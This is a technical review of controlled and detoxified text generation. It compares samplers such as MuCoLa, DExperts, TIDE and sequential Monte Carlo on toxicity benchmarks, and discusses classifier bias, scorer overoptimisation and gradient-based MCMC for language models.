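Most of this research uses a test from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The test uses 100,000 sentences from English web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cuts each sentence in half. A language model is given the first half as a prompt and continues it 25 times, by up to 20 tokens each time. Perspective API, a commercial service for moderating online comments, then scores the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1.

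Perspective counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Its score is an estimated probability, so 0.9 means that the service is more certain than at 0.6, not that the text is worse. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of continuation $j$ for prompt $i$, the two usual measures over $M$ prompts are

$$\text{average maximum toxicity}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max_j s_{ij},\qquad \text{toxicity probability}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\max_j s_{ij}\ge 0.5\big]$$

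Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability both describe the worst of 25 continuations. GPT-2 Large has a toxicity probability of 52% on non-toxic prompts, meaning that 52% of those prompts produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. If all prompts were equally risky, a rate of about 3% per continuation would produce that figure.

### Samplers and trained controllers

Kumar and colleagues ran MuCoLa on 10,000 non-toxic prompts. They trained a toxicity classifier on human-labelled comments and required its toxicity estimate to fall below 0.01. They used Perspective only to evaluate the outputs. The table adds DExperts with large experts, which they left out. Perplexity is best when close to that of uncontrolled GPT-2. The last column gives the share of distinct word pairs, a measure of diversity.

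| System | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, no control | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| FUDGE | 0.437 | 37.1% | 13.0 | 0.78 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.302 | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.82 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |
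| MuCoLa | 0.308 | 8.8% | 29.9 | 0.82 |

MuCoLa has the lowest toxicity probability and about the same average maximum toxicity as DExperts. Its perplexity is clearly better than that of the small experts but only slightly better than that of the large ones. Human raters found MuCoLa and DExperts equal on toxicity and fluency, and MuCoLa better at staying on topic. But MuCoLa is 15 to 20 times slower than ordinary left-to-right generation.

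Liu and colleagues, who developed DExperts, took 16 hours to train the large toxicity experts. They also trained a pair on samples of about 650 comments, which took about three minutes on one GPU. That pair still reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level.

A much simpler method may do as well as any of these. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) generated up to four continuations and kept the first that a BERT classifier scored below 0.01 for toxicity. If none qualified, they kept the one with the lowest score. On non-toxic prompts, this cut their model's toxicity probability from 44% to 5%, while PPLM cut it only to 25%. That is an 89% reduction, compared with 83% for MuCoLa, although the language models and prompt sets differed. Harmless continuations are common for such prompts, so four attempts usually include one. They are rarer for toxic prompts,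 where the filter left a toxicity probability of 31%.

Pynadath and Zhang later compared their sampler, DAB, with several others on 1,000 of the prompts. LM-Steer is a trained controller. A classifier estimates grammaticality, and the repetition column measures repeated three-word sequences.

| System | Internal toxicity | Average maximum toxicity | Predicted toxic | Grammaticality | Repetition | Perplexity |
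|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuCoLa | 0.098 | 0.269 | 7.6% | 0.69 | 0.006 | 58.0 |
| COLD | 0.136 | 0.266 | 10.2% | 0.67 | 0.024 | 38.9 |
| BOLT | 0.065 | 0.264 | 6.8% | 0.83 | 0.001 | 27.3 |
| LM-Steer | – | 0.265 | 7.9% | 0.72 | 0.006 | 52.7 |
| DAB | 0.057 | 0.211 | 6.8% | 0.81 | 0.001 | 25.6 |

BOLT's internal toxicity score is less than half of COLD's, but their average maximum toxicity, as measured by Perspective, is almost the same. Lowering the internal score therefore barely improved that measure, though BOLT produced fewer texts above the toxicity threshold. DAB clearly lowered the average maximum toxicity and had good fluency.

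### Scores that go out of date

*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports an average maximum toxicity of 0.385 for uncontrolled GPT-2, 0.520 for PPLM and 0.428 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on non-toxic text. The PPLM and fine-tuning figures are identical to those published in 2021, while the GPT-2 figure is new. Perspective changed in the meantime, so the higher figures may not mean that either method made GPT-2 more toxic.

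Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect of such changes. When they rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts in February 2023, the number scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The average maximum toxicity of one recent detoxification method fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months for the same texts. Rescoring also changed the ranking of some models in HELM, a widely used benchmark. They found no announcement that would explain such large differences, and they advise researchers to rescore all the texts they compare.

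Where that isn't possible, it is safer to compare each method with a GPT-2 score from its own period. By that measure, MuCoLa reduced average maximum toxicity by 42% and DExperts by 40 to 43%. TRACE, the controller that trains in seconds, reduced it by 58% (from 0.385 to 0.163), with a perplexity of 29.8 and little loss of diversity. Even MuCoLa's 42% may be too high, because its GPT-2 row also matches the one from 2021.

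Perspective API will close on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and texts can't be rescored with it after that. Comparing a new method with old ones will then require scoring the old methods' outputs with a different judge, which is possible only if those outputs are public.

### When one classifier steers and judges

In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) share Mix and Match's aim of using any black-box scorer without training. Their method, TIDE, slightly perturbs the vectors that represent the prompt, generates a continuation for each perturbation, and moves the vectors in the direction that lowered the toxicity score. It stops when the score falls below 0.5. They tested it on 1,199 especially difficult prompts, with three continuations each. RAD is a controller that adjusts token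 probabilities with a specially trained reward model.

| System on GPT-2 Large | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.591 | 63.9% | 4.1 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 56.2% | 4.2 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 25.0% | 7.5 |
| RAD, weight 50 | 0.209 | 12.0% | 5.5 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.3% | 5.5 |

TIDE's 0.3% is less impressive than it looks because Perspective was used both to steer the text and to evaluate it, with the same threshold. When the same GPT-2 texts were scored with Detoxify, an open-source classifier, TIDE's lead over RAD shrank from 0.053 to 0.007 (0.114 against 0.121). On the newer Qwen3-4B, TIDE kept a large lead under Detoxify, at 0.091 against 0.237. The method does work, but evaluating it with Perspective exaggerated its advantage on GPT-2. TIDE was also slower on GPT-2, taking 4.4 seconds per prompt compared with 0.6 for RAD. The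 comparison doesn't include diversity.

All these systems chose nearly the most probable token at each step, which explains the low perplexities. Saglam and Kalogerias found that another token-by-token method stops working under this setting, and DExperts may have had the same problem.

### Which harmless texts the classifier rejects

Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate the texts. Human ratings of toxicity fell along with Perspective's, so detoxification had a real effect. But after strong detoxification, most of the texts that Perspective still scored above 0.75 were false alarms. In the most heavily filtered model, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

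The scorer's errors begin with its training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews 2019 work by Sap and colleagues, in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Human annotators labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when they knew the likely dialect. Identity terms cause a similar problem. Abusive comments often mention the groups they attack, so a classifier may learn to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse.

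*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied fine-tuning, PPLM, GeDi and a best-of-ten filter to GPT-2. Where perplexity could be calculated, it measured how poorly the detoxified models predicted harmless tweets. PPLM multiplied the perplexity of harmless tweets in white-aligned English by 2.1, and that of tweets mentioning minority identities by 4.3. Without detoxification, tweets in African American English had about three times the perplexity of equivalent tweets in white-aligned English. Increasing GeDi's weight raised that ratio to almost 400.

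Training the controllers on news comments and testing them on tweets caused some of the damage, but that alone doesn't explain the difference between dialects. Human raters also judged the detoxified models' continuations to be worse in topic, fluency and style when the prompt was in African American English.

The classifier's weight in Mix and Match has an effect like that of GeDi's weight. Suppose a classifier gives a harmless sentence a 0.80 probability of being non-toxic because it mentions a minority, and gives an equally fluent sentence without the mention 0.99. At a weight of 1, the first sentence is 0.81 times as probable as the second. At a weight of 40, which Mix and Match uses for prompted sentiment, it is about 1/5,000 as probable.

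Perplexity can fail to reveal such a loss. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text of $n$ tokens with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the model's loss per token rises by at most

$$-\frac{\ln\varepsilon}{n}$$

A filter could accept only 1% of texts about women and all other texts. Texts about women would become far rarer, but the loss on a 100-token text would rise by at most 0.046 per token, which raises perplexity by less than 5%.

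Classifiers also miss abuse. Gehman and colleagues note that toxicity detectors rely too heavily on swearwords and slurs. A sampler that edits single words could lower the score by replacing a slur with a neutral word while leaving the insult in place, especially if a Hamming penalty discourages further changes. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited commercial moderation services and found both excessive and insufficient moderation of hate speech against particular groups.

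Trained controllers make these errors too. GeDi, PPLM and the DExperts models learn from the same kind of labelled comments, and Xu and colleagues found the bias in every method they tested. Mix and Match at least lets a user replace a biased classifier, but that only helps if a better one exists.

### Too much optimisation

Recent work studies the same danger in best-of-N selection, which generates N texts and returns the one with the highest reward. Generating more texts takes more computation but can make the result worse. Suppose that 5% of texts have the attribute, and the scorer ranks these above ordinary texts. Another 0.1% lack the attribute, but the scorer mistakenly gives them the highest scores of all.

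| Texts generated | Chance that the chosen text has the attribute |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

Enlarging the pool at first makes it more likely to contain a good text, but eventually the pool is also likely to contain a bad text that the scorer rates highest, and that text is then selected. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect reward must eventually reduce true quality. Its remedy, HedgeTune, tunes the strength of optimisation instead of maximising it. For Mix and Match, that would mean limiting the scorer's weight or the number of sweeps.

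*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) examines whether a better selection rule could keep improving results as computation grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes one. In its experiments, ordinary best-of-N improved and then got worse as N grew, while the cautious version kept improving. The paper attributes the decline to texts unlike the reward model's training data, so the cautious version assumes lower rewards for those texts.

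### What the remedies can fix

A second classifier helps most if its mistakes differ from the first's. In the 1% example, adding an equally accurate classifier with independent errors and keeping only texts that both pass would raise the share with the attribute from 32% to 96%. If the second classifier also passed half of the texts that the first wrongly passed, the share would be only 48%. Toxicity classifiers trained on the same comments probably share many errors.

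Kumar and colleagues tried using two classifiers together to control sentiment. Steering with a movie-review classifier alone produced positive text 88.0% of the time, according to a judge trained on 15 datasets, and steering with a Yelp classifier alone did so 83.0% of the time. Using both raised the figure to 96.0%, but the share of distinct three-word sequences fell from at least 0.80 to 0.74. For toxicity, a second classifier would also reject some harmless texts that the first accepts. Two independent classifiers that each reject 2% of harmless texts would together reject almost 4%.

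A threshold limits how strongly the classifier steers the sampler. Once MuCoLa's classifier estimates toxicity below 0.01, its influence gradually fades and the language model increasingly determines the text, so the sampler gains nothing from an even lower score. In a test on 100 prompts, stricter thresholds reduced toxicity with little effect on perplexity. But a harmless sentence that the classifier scores at 0.2 still fails a threshold of 0.01, and a threshold loose enough to admit it would also admit more toxic text.

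Calibration makes a score of 0.75 mean that 75% of such texts are toxic, but only for the kind of text used to calibrate the classifier. Gehman and colleagues agreed with Perspective on 88% of 100 human-written documents and on 80% of 100 GPT-2 texts. Steering makes the scores less reliable still. Suppose 75 of 100 texts that score 0.75 are toxic. If steering removes 90% of the toxic texts and none of the harmless ones, only about 23% of the remaining texts are toxic, although they still score 0.75. To correct the scores, someone would have to recalibrate the classifier on the sampler's own output, with new human labels.

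A held-out judge can reveal when a sampler has exploited the quirks of one classifier. *Inference-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Models via Importance Weighting* (2025) reports results from both the classifier used for steering and a judge trained on different data. Its test deliberately steers toward toxic text, which makes up only 0.8% of the unsteered model's output, so false passes matter here much as they do in the 1% example.

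A second classifier cannot expose an error it shares with the first, so some human ratings are still necessary. After Welbl and colleagues detoxified their model, Perspective gave the model a toxicity probability of 22% on prompts in African American English and 14% on prompts in white-aligned English. Human raters judged 100 continuations for each dialect and found similarly low toxicity in both.

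## Can other samplers make the approach practical with current language models?

Mix and Match writes with BERT, a small model from 2018, and changes one token at a time. Other samplers let a left-to-right language model supply the text but keep a target distribution that combines the model with a scorer:

$$\pi(X)\propto p_{\text{LM}}(X)\,c(X)^{\alpha}$$

Here $c(X)$ is the scorer's output for the whole text, such as a classifier's probability of "positive", and $\alpha$ is its weight. Some of these samplers follow the gradient of the energy. Others write several texts in parallel and copy the promising ones, or repeatedly rewrite the end of a draft. The gradient samplers have been used with attribute classifiers. Most recent work on the other methods uses a sentence structure, a grammar or the model's own probabilities as the target, so it is only indirect evidence of how well they control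 attributes such as sentiment.

### Drawing N texts and keeping the best

Any such sampler has to compete with best-of-N selection. If a fraction $r$ of the language model's texts have the attribute, the probability that at least one of $N$ texts has it is $1-(1-r)^N$.

| Share of texts with the attribute | Texts needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
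| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers are small compared with the computation a Markov chain needs. In the earlier example of a 20-token sentence, Mix and Match processed 108,000 tokens to score fluency and another 5,400 to score sentiment. A left-to-right model of BERT's size processes about 20 tokens to generate such a sentence, and the classifier processes 20 more to score it. The same amount of computation could therefore produce and score about 2,800 complete sentences, enough for an attribute found in one text in a thousand. With a model of 8 billion parameters, about 73 times BERT's size, it could still produce and score about 75. The advantage is somewhat smaller than these counts suggest because GPUs are less efficient at generating tokens one by one than at scoring whole texts. But best-of-N can generate all its candidates in parallel, whereas the chain has to take 270 steps in order.

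Best-of-N also limits how far the scorer can distort the output. It returns one of $N$ texts sampled from the language model, so no text becomes more than $N$ times as probable as it was under the model alone. In contrast, a classifier weight of 40 makes a text that scores 0.99 about 700 billion times more probable relative to one that scores 0.50.

### Following the gradient

Mix and Match treats its attribute scorers as black boxes. If a scorer is a neural network with accessible internals, one can also compute the gradient of its energy, which gives the direction in which small changes to the input would lower the energy fastest. Langevin dynamics combines steps in this direction with random noise $\epsilon$:

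$$y^{(n+1)}=y^{(n)}-\eta\,\nabla E(y^{(n)})+\epsilon^{(n)}$$

For continuous quantities, small steps with the right amount of noise produce samples from the distribution proportional to $e^{-E}$. A single step can also change every position in the text. But there is nothing halfway between two words, so small steps don't directly apply to text.

Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, get around this with "soft" tokens. Each position holds one number for every token in the vocabulary, so it can be, say, 60% "good" and 40% "great". COLD works as follows:

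1. Start with a soft draft of fixed length.
2. Compute its energy from weighted terms for fluency and for requirements such as keywords or a good fit with the text that follows.
3. Take a Langevin step and repeat.
4. Convert the draft to words from left to right. At each position, the language model lists its most probable tokens, and COLD picks the one with the highest value in the soft draft.

In one test, COLD filled in the missing middle of a story. Human raters gave it 2.96 for overall coherence, compared with 2.87 for an earlier gradient method and 2.70 for a language model given only the beginning. COLD can also generate several texts and select one, so best-of-N selection may account for part of its quality.

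MuCoLa, the sampler of Kumar and colleagues, represents each token by its vector in the language model's embedding table. For GPT-2 Large, this takes 1,280 numbers per position instead of about 50,000. MuCoLa runs for up to 250 steps, and after each one it replaces every vector with that of the nearest token. In a memory test, it could handle texts of 500 tokens, while a version with vocabulary-sized soft tokens ran out of memory beyond 20.

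MuCoLa's thresholds, described earlier for toxicity, also remove the need to set weights by hand, because MuCoLa adjusts each scorer's weight as it runs. On a task that required four or five given words, MuCoLa reached 99.7% keyword coverage with a perplexity of 23.5, compared with 94.5% and 55.0 for COLD. But thresholds can't reconcile conflicting demands. When Kumar and colleagues asked for a positive text that contained a typically negative word, or the reverse, MuCoLa failed about 90% of the time.

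### Do the gradient samplers reach their target?

*Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* tests gradient samplers on a small model whose exact distribution is known. Neither COLD nor MuCoLa matched that distribution. Structured Voronoi Sampling (SVS) did, but only because the small model is symmetrical, and SVS would not match the distribution of a real language model.

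COLD's fluency term shows one way in which this can happen. At each position, the term compares the soft token with the language model's prediction:

$$\sum_{v}p_{\text{LM}}(v)\,\log \tilde p(v)$$

where $\tilde p(v)$ is the share of word $v$ in the soft token, and a higher value is better. Suppose that the language model gives "served", "terrible" and "wonderful" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A soft token with exactly these shares scores −1.03. One that is 98% "served" and 1% each of the others scores −2.31, and a definite word scores minus infinity. Taken literally, the formula prefers undecided drafts and gives every real sentence infinite energy. The final conversion to words then produces a sentence, but its probability doesn't follow from the energy of that sentence.

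MuCoLa's problem is that it moves to the nearest token without an acceptance test. Imagine a vocabulary of two words with vectors 0 and 1, an energy that rises in a straight line between them, and a target that gives the first word a probability of 90%. The share of samples at the first word then depends on the step size $\eta$:

| Step size | First word, with MuCoLa's update | Target |
|---|---|---|
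| 0.01 | 76% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 90% |

Some step size between 0.1 and 0.5 would give 90%, but nobody could find it without already knowing the answer. MuCoLa also gradually reduces the noise. With the noise scaled by $\beta$, Langevin dynamics targets $e^{-E/\beta}$, so as $\beta$ approaches zero, the method becomes a search for the lowest energy.

SVS divides the space of vectors into cells, each containing all the points closest to one token's vector. The cells are equal in size in a symmetrical model, but they differ in a real model's vocabulary, and the larger ones can collect too much probability.

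The remedy is the Metropolis-Hastings rule. The corrected sampler p-NCG proposes only real tokens. If $X$ stands for the sequence of token vectors in the current text, it proposes a new text $\bar X$ with probability

$$q(\bar X\mid X)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla E(X)\cdot(\bar X-X)-\tfrac{1}{2s}\lVert \bar X-X\rVert_p^p\Big)$$

where $s$ sets the step size. The first term favours tokens in the downhill direction, and the second favours tokens with nearby vectors. The sampler then accepts or rejects the proposal, with the usual correction for how likely the reverse proposal is. In the two-word example, this would give 90% at any step size, though a poor step size would slow the chain down. The second corrected sampler, GwL, uses a similar proposal for one position at a time.

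*Principled Gradient-Based MCMC for Conditional Sampling of Text* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the same work, reports that the corrected samplers produced more fluent text and met the control objectives better than the earlier ones. Reaching the target was therefore useful in practice as well as in theory. As with Mix and Match, the samplers are still guaranteed to reach it only if they run long enough.

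### What gradients require

Like BOLT, MuCoLa can't use an ordinary classifier. Its scorers must share the language model's table of token vectors, so Kumar and colleagues retrained RoBERTa with GPT-2 Large's token vectors. Switching to a language model with a different vocabulary means retraining every scorer. Word counts and other rules have no gradient unless someone designs a smooth substitute.

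One of their experiments avoids the problem by using GPT-2 as its own scorer. It compares the text's probability after a description of the positive label with its probability after a description of the negative one. This requires no training. A broadly trained judge rated 93.0% of the resulting text positive, compared with 61.3% without control, but perplexity rose from 38.6 to 53.0. A current model should judge sentiment better than GPT-2, but a model that can identify the label well can usually also follow a prompt asking for it.

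Best-of-N could draw 15 to 20 texts in the time MuCoLa takes to produce one. For toxicity, the filter with at most four attempts did about as well as MuCoLa. MuCoLa also needs a fixed length, and its 50-token texts often ended in repetition.

### Writing several texts and copying the promising ones

Sequential Monte Carlo keeps the left-to-right order and needs no gradients. It writes $M$ texts, called particles, at the same time:

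1. Extend every particle by one token.
2. Multiply its weight by the new prefix score divided by the old one.
3. If the weights have become very uneven, draw $M$ particles at random in proportion to their weights. Good ones get several copies and bad ones disappear. Make the weights equal again and continue.
4. When a particle is complete, replace its prefix score with the scorer's result for the whole text.

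In the earlier FUDGE example of continuing "the food was", ten particles would typically include five with "served", three with "terrible" and two with "wonderful". Weighting each particle by its chance of ending up positive gives the three groups totals of 2.5, 0.06 and 1.94. Copying the particles in proportion to their weights then gives the three words the same shares as FUDGE does.

Each copying step reduces variety because the copies share a beginning, so samplers usually copy only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold. This size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, equals $M$ when all weights are the same and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. Here it is about 6.5 out of 10, so a sampler with a threshold of half the particles would not copy yet.

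Copying is most useful when a text has to meet several requirements in turn. Suppose a text has three parts, each with an independent 5% chance of being right, so only one text in 8,000 gets all three right. With 59 particles and a copying step after each part, the chance that at least one particle succeeds at every stage is about 86%. Best-of-N would need almost 16,000 texts for the same chance. The 86% figure assumes that the sampler can detect a correct part as soon as it is complete.

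### Scoring unfinished text

Sentiment can rarely be judged reliably from a prefix. At a classifier weight of 1, the ideal score for a prefix is the probability that the finished text will have the desired sentiment. FUDGE trains a predictor to estimate this probability, but an ordinary classifier can't supply it. Sequential Monte Carlo therefore has the same problem as the trained controllers.

The consequences of a bad prefix score are different, though. Along a particle's path, each new score cancels the previous one:

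$$\frac{\psi(x_1)}{\psi(\varnothing)}\cdot\frac{\psi(x_1x_2)}{\psi(x_1)}\cdots\frac{c(X)^\alpha}{\psi(X)}=\frac{c(X)^\alpha}{\psi(\varnothing)}$$

where $\psi$ is the prefix score and $\varnothing$ is the empty text. Copying resets the weights but preserves this correction on average. With enough particles, the result therefore approaches the target even if $\psi$ is inaccurate, as long as $\psi$ is never zero for a prefix that could end well. FUDGE has no such correction, so its predictor's errors remain in the output. With eight or 32 particles, however, a bad score can easily eliminate every good beginning, and a particle that has disappeared can't come back.

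In *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025) control a sentence's grammatical structure rather than an attribute such as sentiment. The user supplies a syntax tree without the words, and the language model fills them in. A ready-made parser based on BERT scores the finished sentence. To score unfinished sentences, they trained a similar parser on top of the language model, using a standard collection of parsed English sentences. This prefix parser is less accurate because it has to label each word without seeing the next. Its F1, a measure of how well the predicted phrases match the correct ones, was 68.8 out of 100 with GPT-2 Large and 71.8 with Llama 3 8B, compared with 95.4 for the BERT parser.

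This method is no longer learning-free by the definition used so far, because Xefteri and colleagues trained an auxiliary model to steer generation at each token. That model has to use the same tokens as the language model. Without the copying step, the prefix scorer has no effect, and the method only weights finished sentences with the ready-made parser. That version needs no training but is close to best-of-N.

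In the main test, GPT-2 Large had an F1 of 12.3 without control and 28.3 with 20 particles. An instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B rose from 29.4 to 58.2. Xefteri and colleagues got a much larger gain by adding a simple word-pair model that proposes words with the required part of speech, which raised F1 to about 93 with only six particles. The parser's scores were nearly perfect with or without copying, so most of the improvement came from the better proposals. These proposals also made the sentences less varied, especially with GPT-2. When Llama's prompt included five examples, copying did slightly worse than weighting finished sentences.

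GPT-4 reached 53.3 with five examples in its prompt, and only 70.2 even when the prompt included a sentence with exactly the required structure. Prompting was a weak method for this kind of constraint, though current models may do better.

### Grammar control with hand-written prefix scores

In *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (October 2026), McCurdy, Hoover Vigly and colleagues wrote short programs instead of training a prefix scorer. Their system chats with people learning English and has to use a given construction, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". While the model writes, a text search reduces a penalty once "enjoy" appears. When the reply is complete, a standard parser checks that "enjoy" has such a verb attached. The method is learning-free in the same sense as Mix and Match, since the parser is ready-made. It works because a single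 word strongly suggests that the construction is coming, but there is no equally simple hint for a positive ending.

Given a detailed prompt, Qwen 2 0.5B used the construction in 58% of replies with one particle and 98% with eight. The best earlier result was 96%, from a prompted model 140 times larger. Human raters judged a small sample and found the construction in 35% of Qwen's replies with one particle, 80% with four and 98.5% with 16. They also rated the replies generated with more particles as more appropriate.

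McCurdy and colleagues also ran rejection sampling, which writes the same number of complete replies and uses only the final check. It is the closest test here of best-of-N at equal compute:

| Replies or particles | Sequential Monte Carlo | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 36.0% |
| 4 | 95% | 69.6% |
| 8 | 98% | 82.4% |

The first row shows a flaw in the comparison. With one particle there is nothing to copy, so both methods draw an ordinary reply and should score the same. The difference probably comes from the scoring. Rejection sampling scores zero when no reply passes the parser's check, while a language model judges whatever reply sequential Monte Carlo returns. In the first row, about a third of the replies that failed the parser's check would have satisfied that judge. Applying this share to the other rows raises rejection sampling's score to about 80% with four replies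 and 88% with eight. Sequential Monte Carlo would still lead by 10 to 15 points.

The lead depends on the model being weak. Rejection sampling with Llama 3.1 8B and the same detailed prompt scored 92.8% with a single reply, which leaves little for steering to improve.

A harder test asked for up to six constructions in one reply and included FUDGE as a competitor. For this test, GPT-5.4 wrote the prefix and final checks for 29 constructions, and the researchers corrected eight that had worked poorly in initial runs. All results are for Llama 3.1 8B:

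| Method | One construction | Six constructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 70.6% | 42.0% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 76.0% | 44.7% | 56.2% |
| FUDGE | 81.6% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuning and FUDGE | 86.5% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 8 particles | 82.5% | 66.7% | 71.6% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 32 particles | 86.6% | 68.2% | 78.1% |

A learning-free method therefore beat a trained controller on average, but it used at least eight times the computation of ordinary generation. Correcting the checks after seeing where they failed may have helped it a little. With eight particles, its replies scored 3.05 out of 5 for content, compared with 4.27 for FUDGE's. They scored only 3.11 with one particle, so the steering caused almost none of the difference.

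Speed was acceptable for a chat. Most of the models wrote more than 100 words per minute even with 32 particles, although Llama 3.1 8B fell to 60, slower than many learners read. When McCurdy and colleagues extended the method to 1,218 constructions, Llama with 16 particles used the right one in 72 to 89% of replies at the difficulty levels with clear results. GPT-5.4, prompted directly, did so in 94 to 97%. The method is most useful for small models on a learner's own device.

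### Rewriting the end of a text

A Markov chain can use a left-to-right model too, if each proposal cuts the draft at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. Suppose that the target is $p_{\text{LM}}(X)\,c(X)^\alpha$ and that the cut is equally likely in both drafts. The probability of proposing a new ending is then the same as the language model's probability for it, so these terms cancel in the Metropolis-Hastings rule:

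$$a(X\to\bar X)=\min\left(1,\left(\frac{c(\bar X)}{c(X)}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

The chance of accepting a change depends only on the scorer's results for the two finished texts. At a weight of 10, the sampler always accepts a change that raises the score from 0.50 to 0.90 and accepts the reverse about 0.3% of the time. It needs no gradients, prefix scores or separate fluency scorer. *QUEST* applies this kind of sampling to translation.

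If the cut always falls at the beginning, each proposal is an independent new text. As the weight grows, the sampler stops accepting anything that scores lower than the current draft, so after $N$ texts it returns the best one. Best-of-N is therefore the extreme case of this sampler. A later cut needs less computation per proposal and keeps a good beginning, but the sampler can't then fix mistakes made before the cut.

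*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) tested early and late cuts. Berg-Kirkpatrick co-wrote both this paper and Mix and Match. The target was a formal grammar, such as the rules for a valid database test file, rather than an attribute classifier. Llama 3.1 8B produced only two valid files in 500 attempts, so rejection sampling was impractical.

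Blocking every invalid token as the model writes guarantees a valid text, but it distorts the relative probabilities of valid texts. Suppose the model begins with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and 1% of its continuations after A are valid, compared with 90% after B. Among the valid texts, 91% should begin with B, but 90% begin with A because blocking invalid tokens later in the text doesn't change the first choice.

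Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use the blocked model only for proposals and use the acceptance rule to correct the distortion. In the example, a sampler that redraws the whole text accepts every proposed change from A to B but only one in 90 from B to A. After ten steps, the share of texts that begin with A falls from 90% to 34%, still well above the correct 9%.

In the experiments, ten steps with random cuts reduced a measure of distance from the target by a factor of 2.1 compared with blocking alone. Cutting where the model was uncertain reduced it by a factor of 2.4, and redrawing the whole text reduced it by a factor of 5.1. Keeping part of the old draft therefore slowed convergence, at least in these short runs.

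They then used 100 generated files as starting points for a program that searches software for bugs. With files from ten-step chains that cut at uncertain points, the program reached 33.7% of the code branches in the SQLite database, compared with 28.3% for files from blocking alone. The samplers that came closest to the target distribution scored slightly below 33.7%, so a closer match didn't make the files more useful. Each file from a chain took up to ten rewrites, so blocking alone could have produced many more than 100 files with the same computation. The experiment doesn't show how well that larger set would have done.

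### Sampling for reasoning

*Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) used the same kind of proposal for mathematics, science and programming. Its target is $p_{\text{LM}}(X)^\alpha$, a sharpened version of the language model's own distribution, as in Karan and Du's work. It uses no external scorer, so the results concern the sampler and not the control of attributes.

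They first corrected a fault in Karan and Du's implementation, which limited each rewrite to the length of the current text, so the chain could shorten a text but never lengthen it. In a two-token example, half of the chains run with this fault ended on an unfinished text that has zero probability under the target distribution. The corrected version lets every rewrite use the full length.

Their second change addresses the problem that made Mix and Match's chains so rigid at high weights. Several chains run in parallel with different values of $\alpha$. A chain with a low value moves freely, and one with a high value stays close to very probable texts. From time to time, neighbouring chains may exchange their texts with probability

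$$\min\Big(1,\;\exp\big[(\alpha_{\text{high}}-\alpha_{\text{low}})\,(\log p_{\text{LM}}(X_{\text{low}})-\log p_{\text{LM}}(X_{\text{high}}))\big]\Big)$$

If the freely moving chain has found the more probable text, the two chains always exchange texts. The sharper chain can then reach a better text without passing through worse ones.

The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy in per cent. GPQA consists of difficult science questions, AIME is a mathematics contest and LiveCodeBench tests programming. PowerSMC applies sequential Monte Carlo to a sharpened distribution of this kind, and GRPO is a form of reward training.

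| Method | MATH500 | GPQA | AIME | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 83.9 | 55.8 | 72.7 | 48.1 |
| Power Sampling (Karan and Du), one chain | 82.2 | 57.6 | 73.3 | 53.5 |
| PowerSMC | 84.1 | 58.0 | 65.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 86.4 | 53.0 | 74.0 | 54.1 |
| One longer chain, equal compute | 85.6 | 59.1 | 75.3 | 54.9 |
| Parallel chains without exchanges, equal compute | 86.0 | 57.6 | 76.7 | – |
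| Parallel chains with exchanges | 88.0 | 60.1 | 78.3 | 58.4 |

The last three rows are the fairest comparison. Exchanges helped on every test, but some of the differences are tiny. On the 60-problem AIME set, the lead of 78.3 over 76.7 is a single problem. On GPQA, the lead over one longer chain is two questions out of 198. On MATH500, the lead over separate chains is ten problems out of 500.

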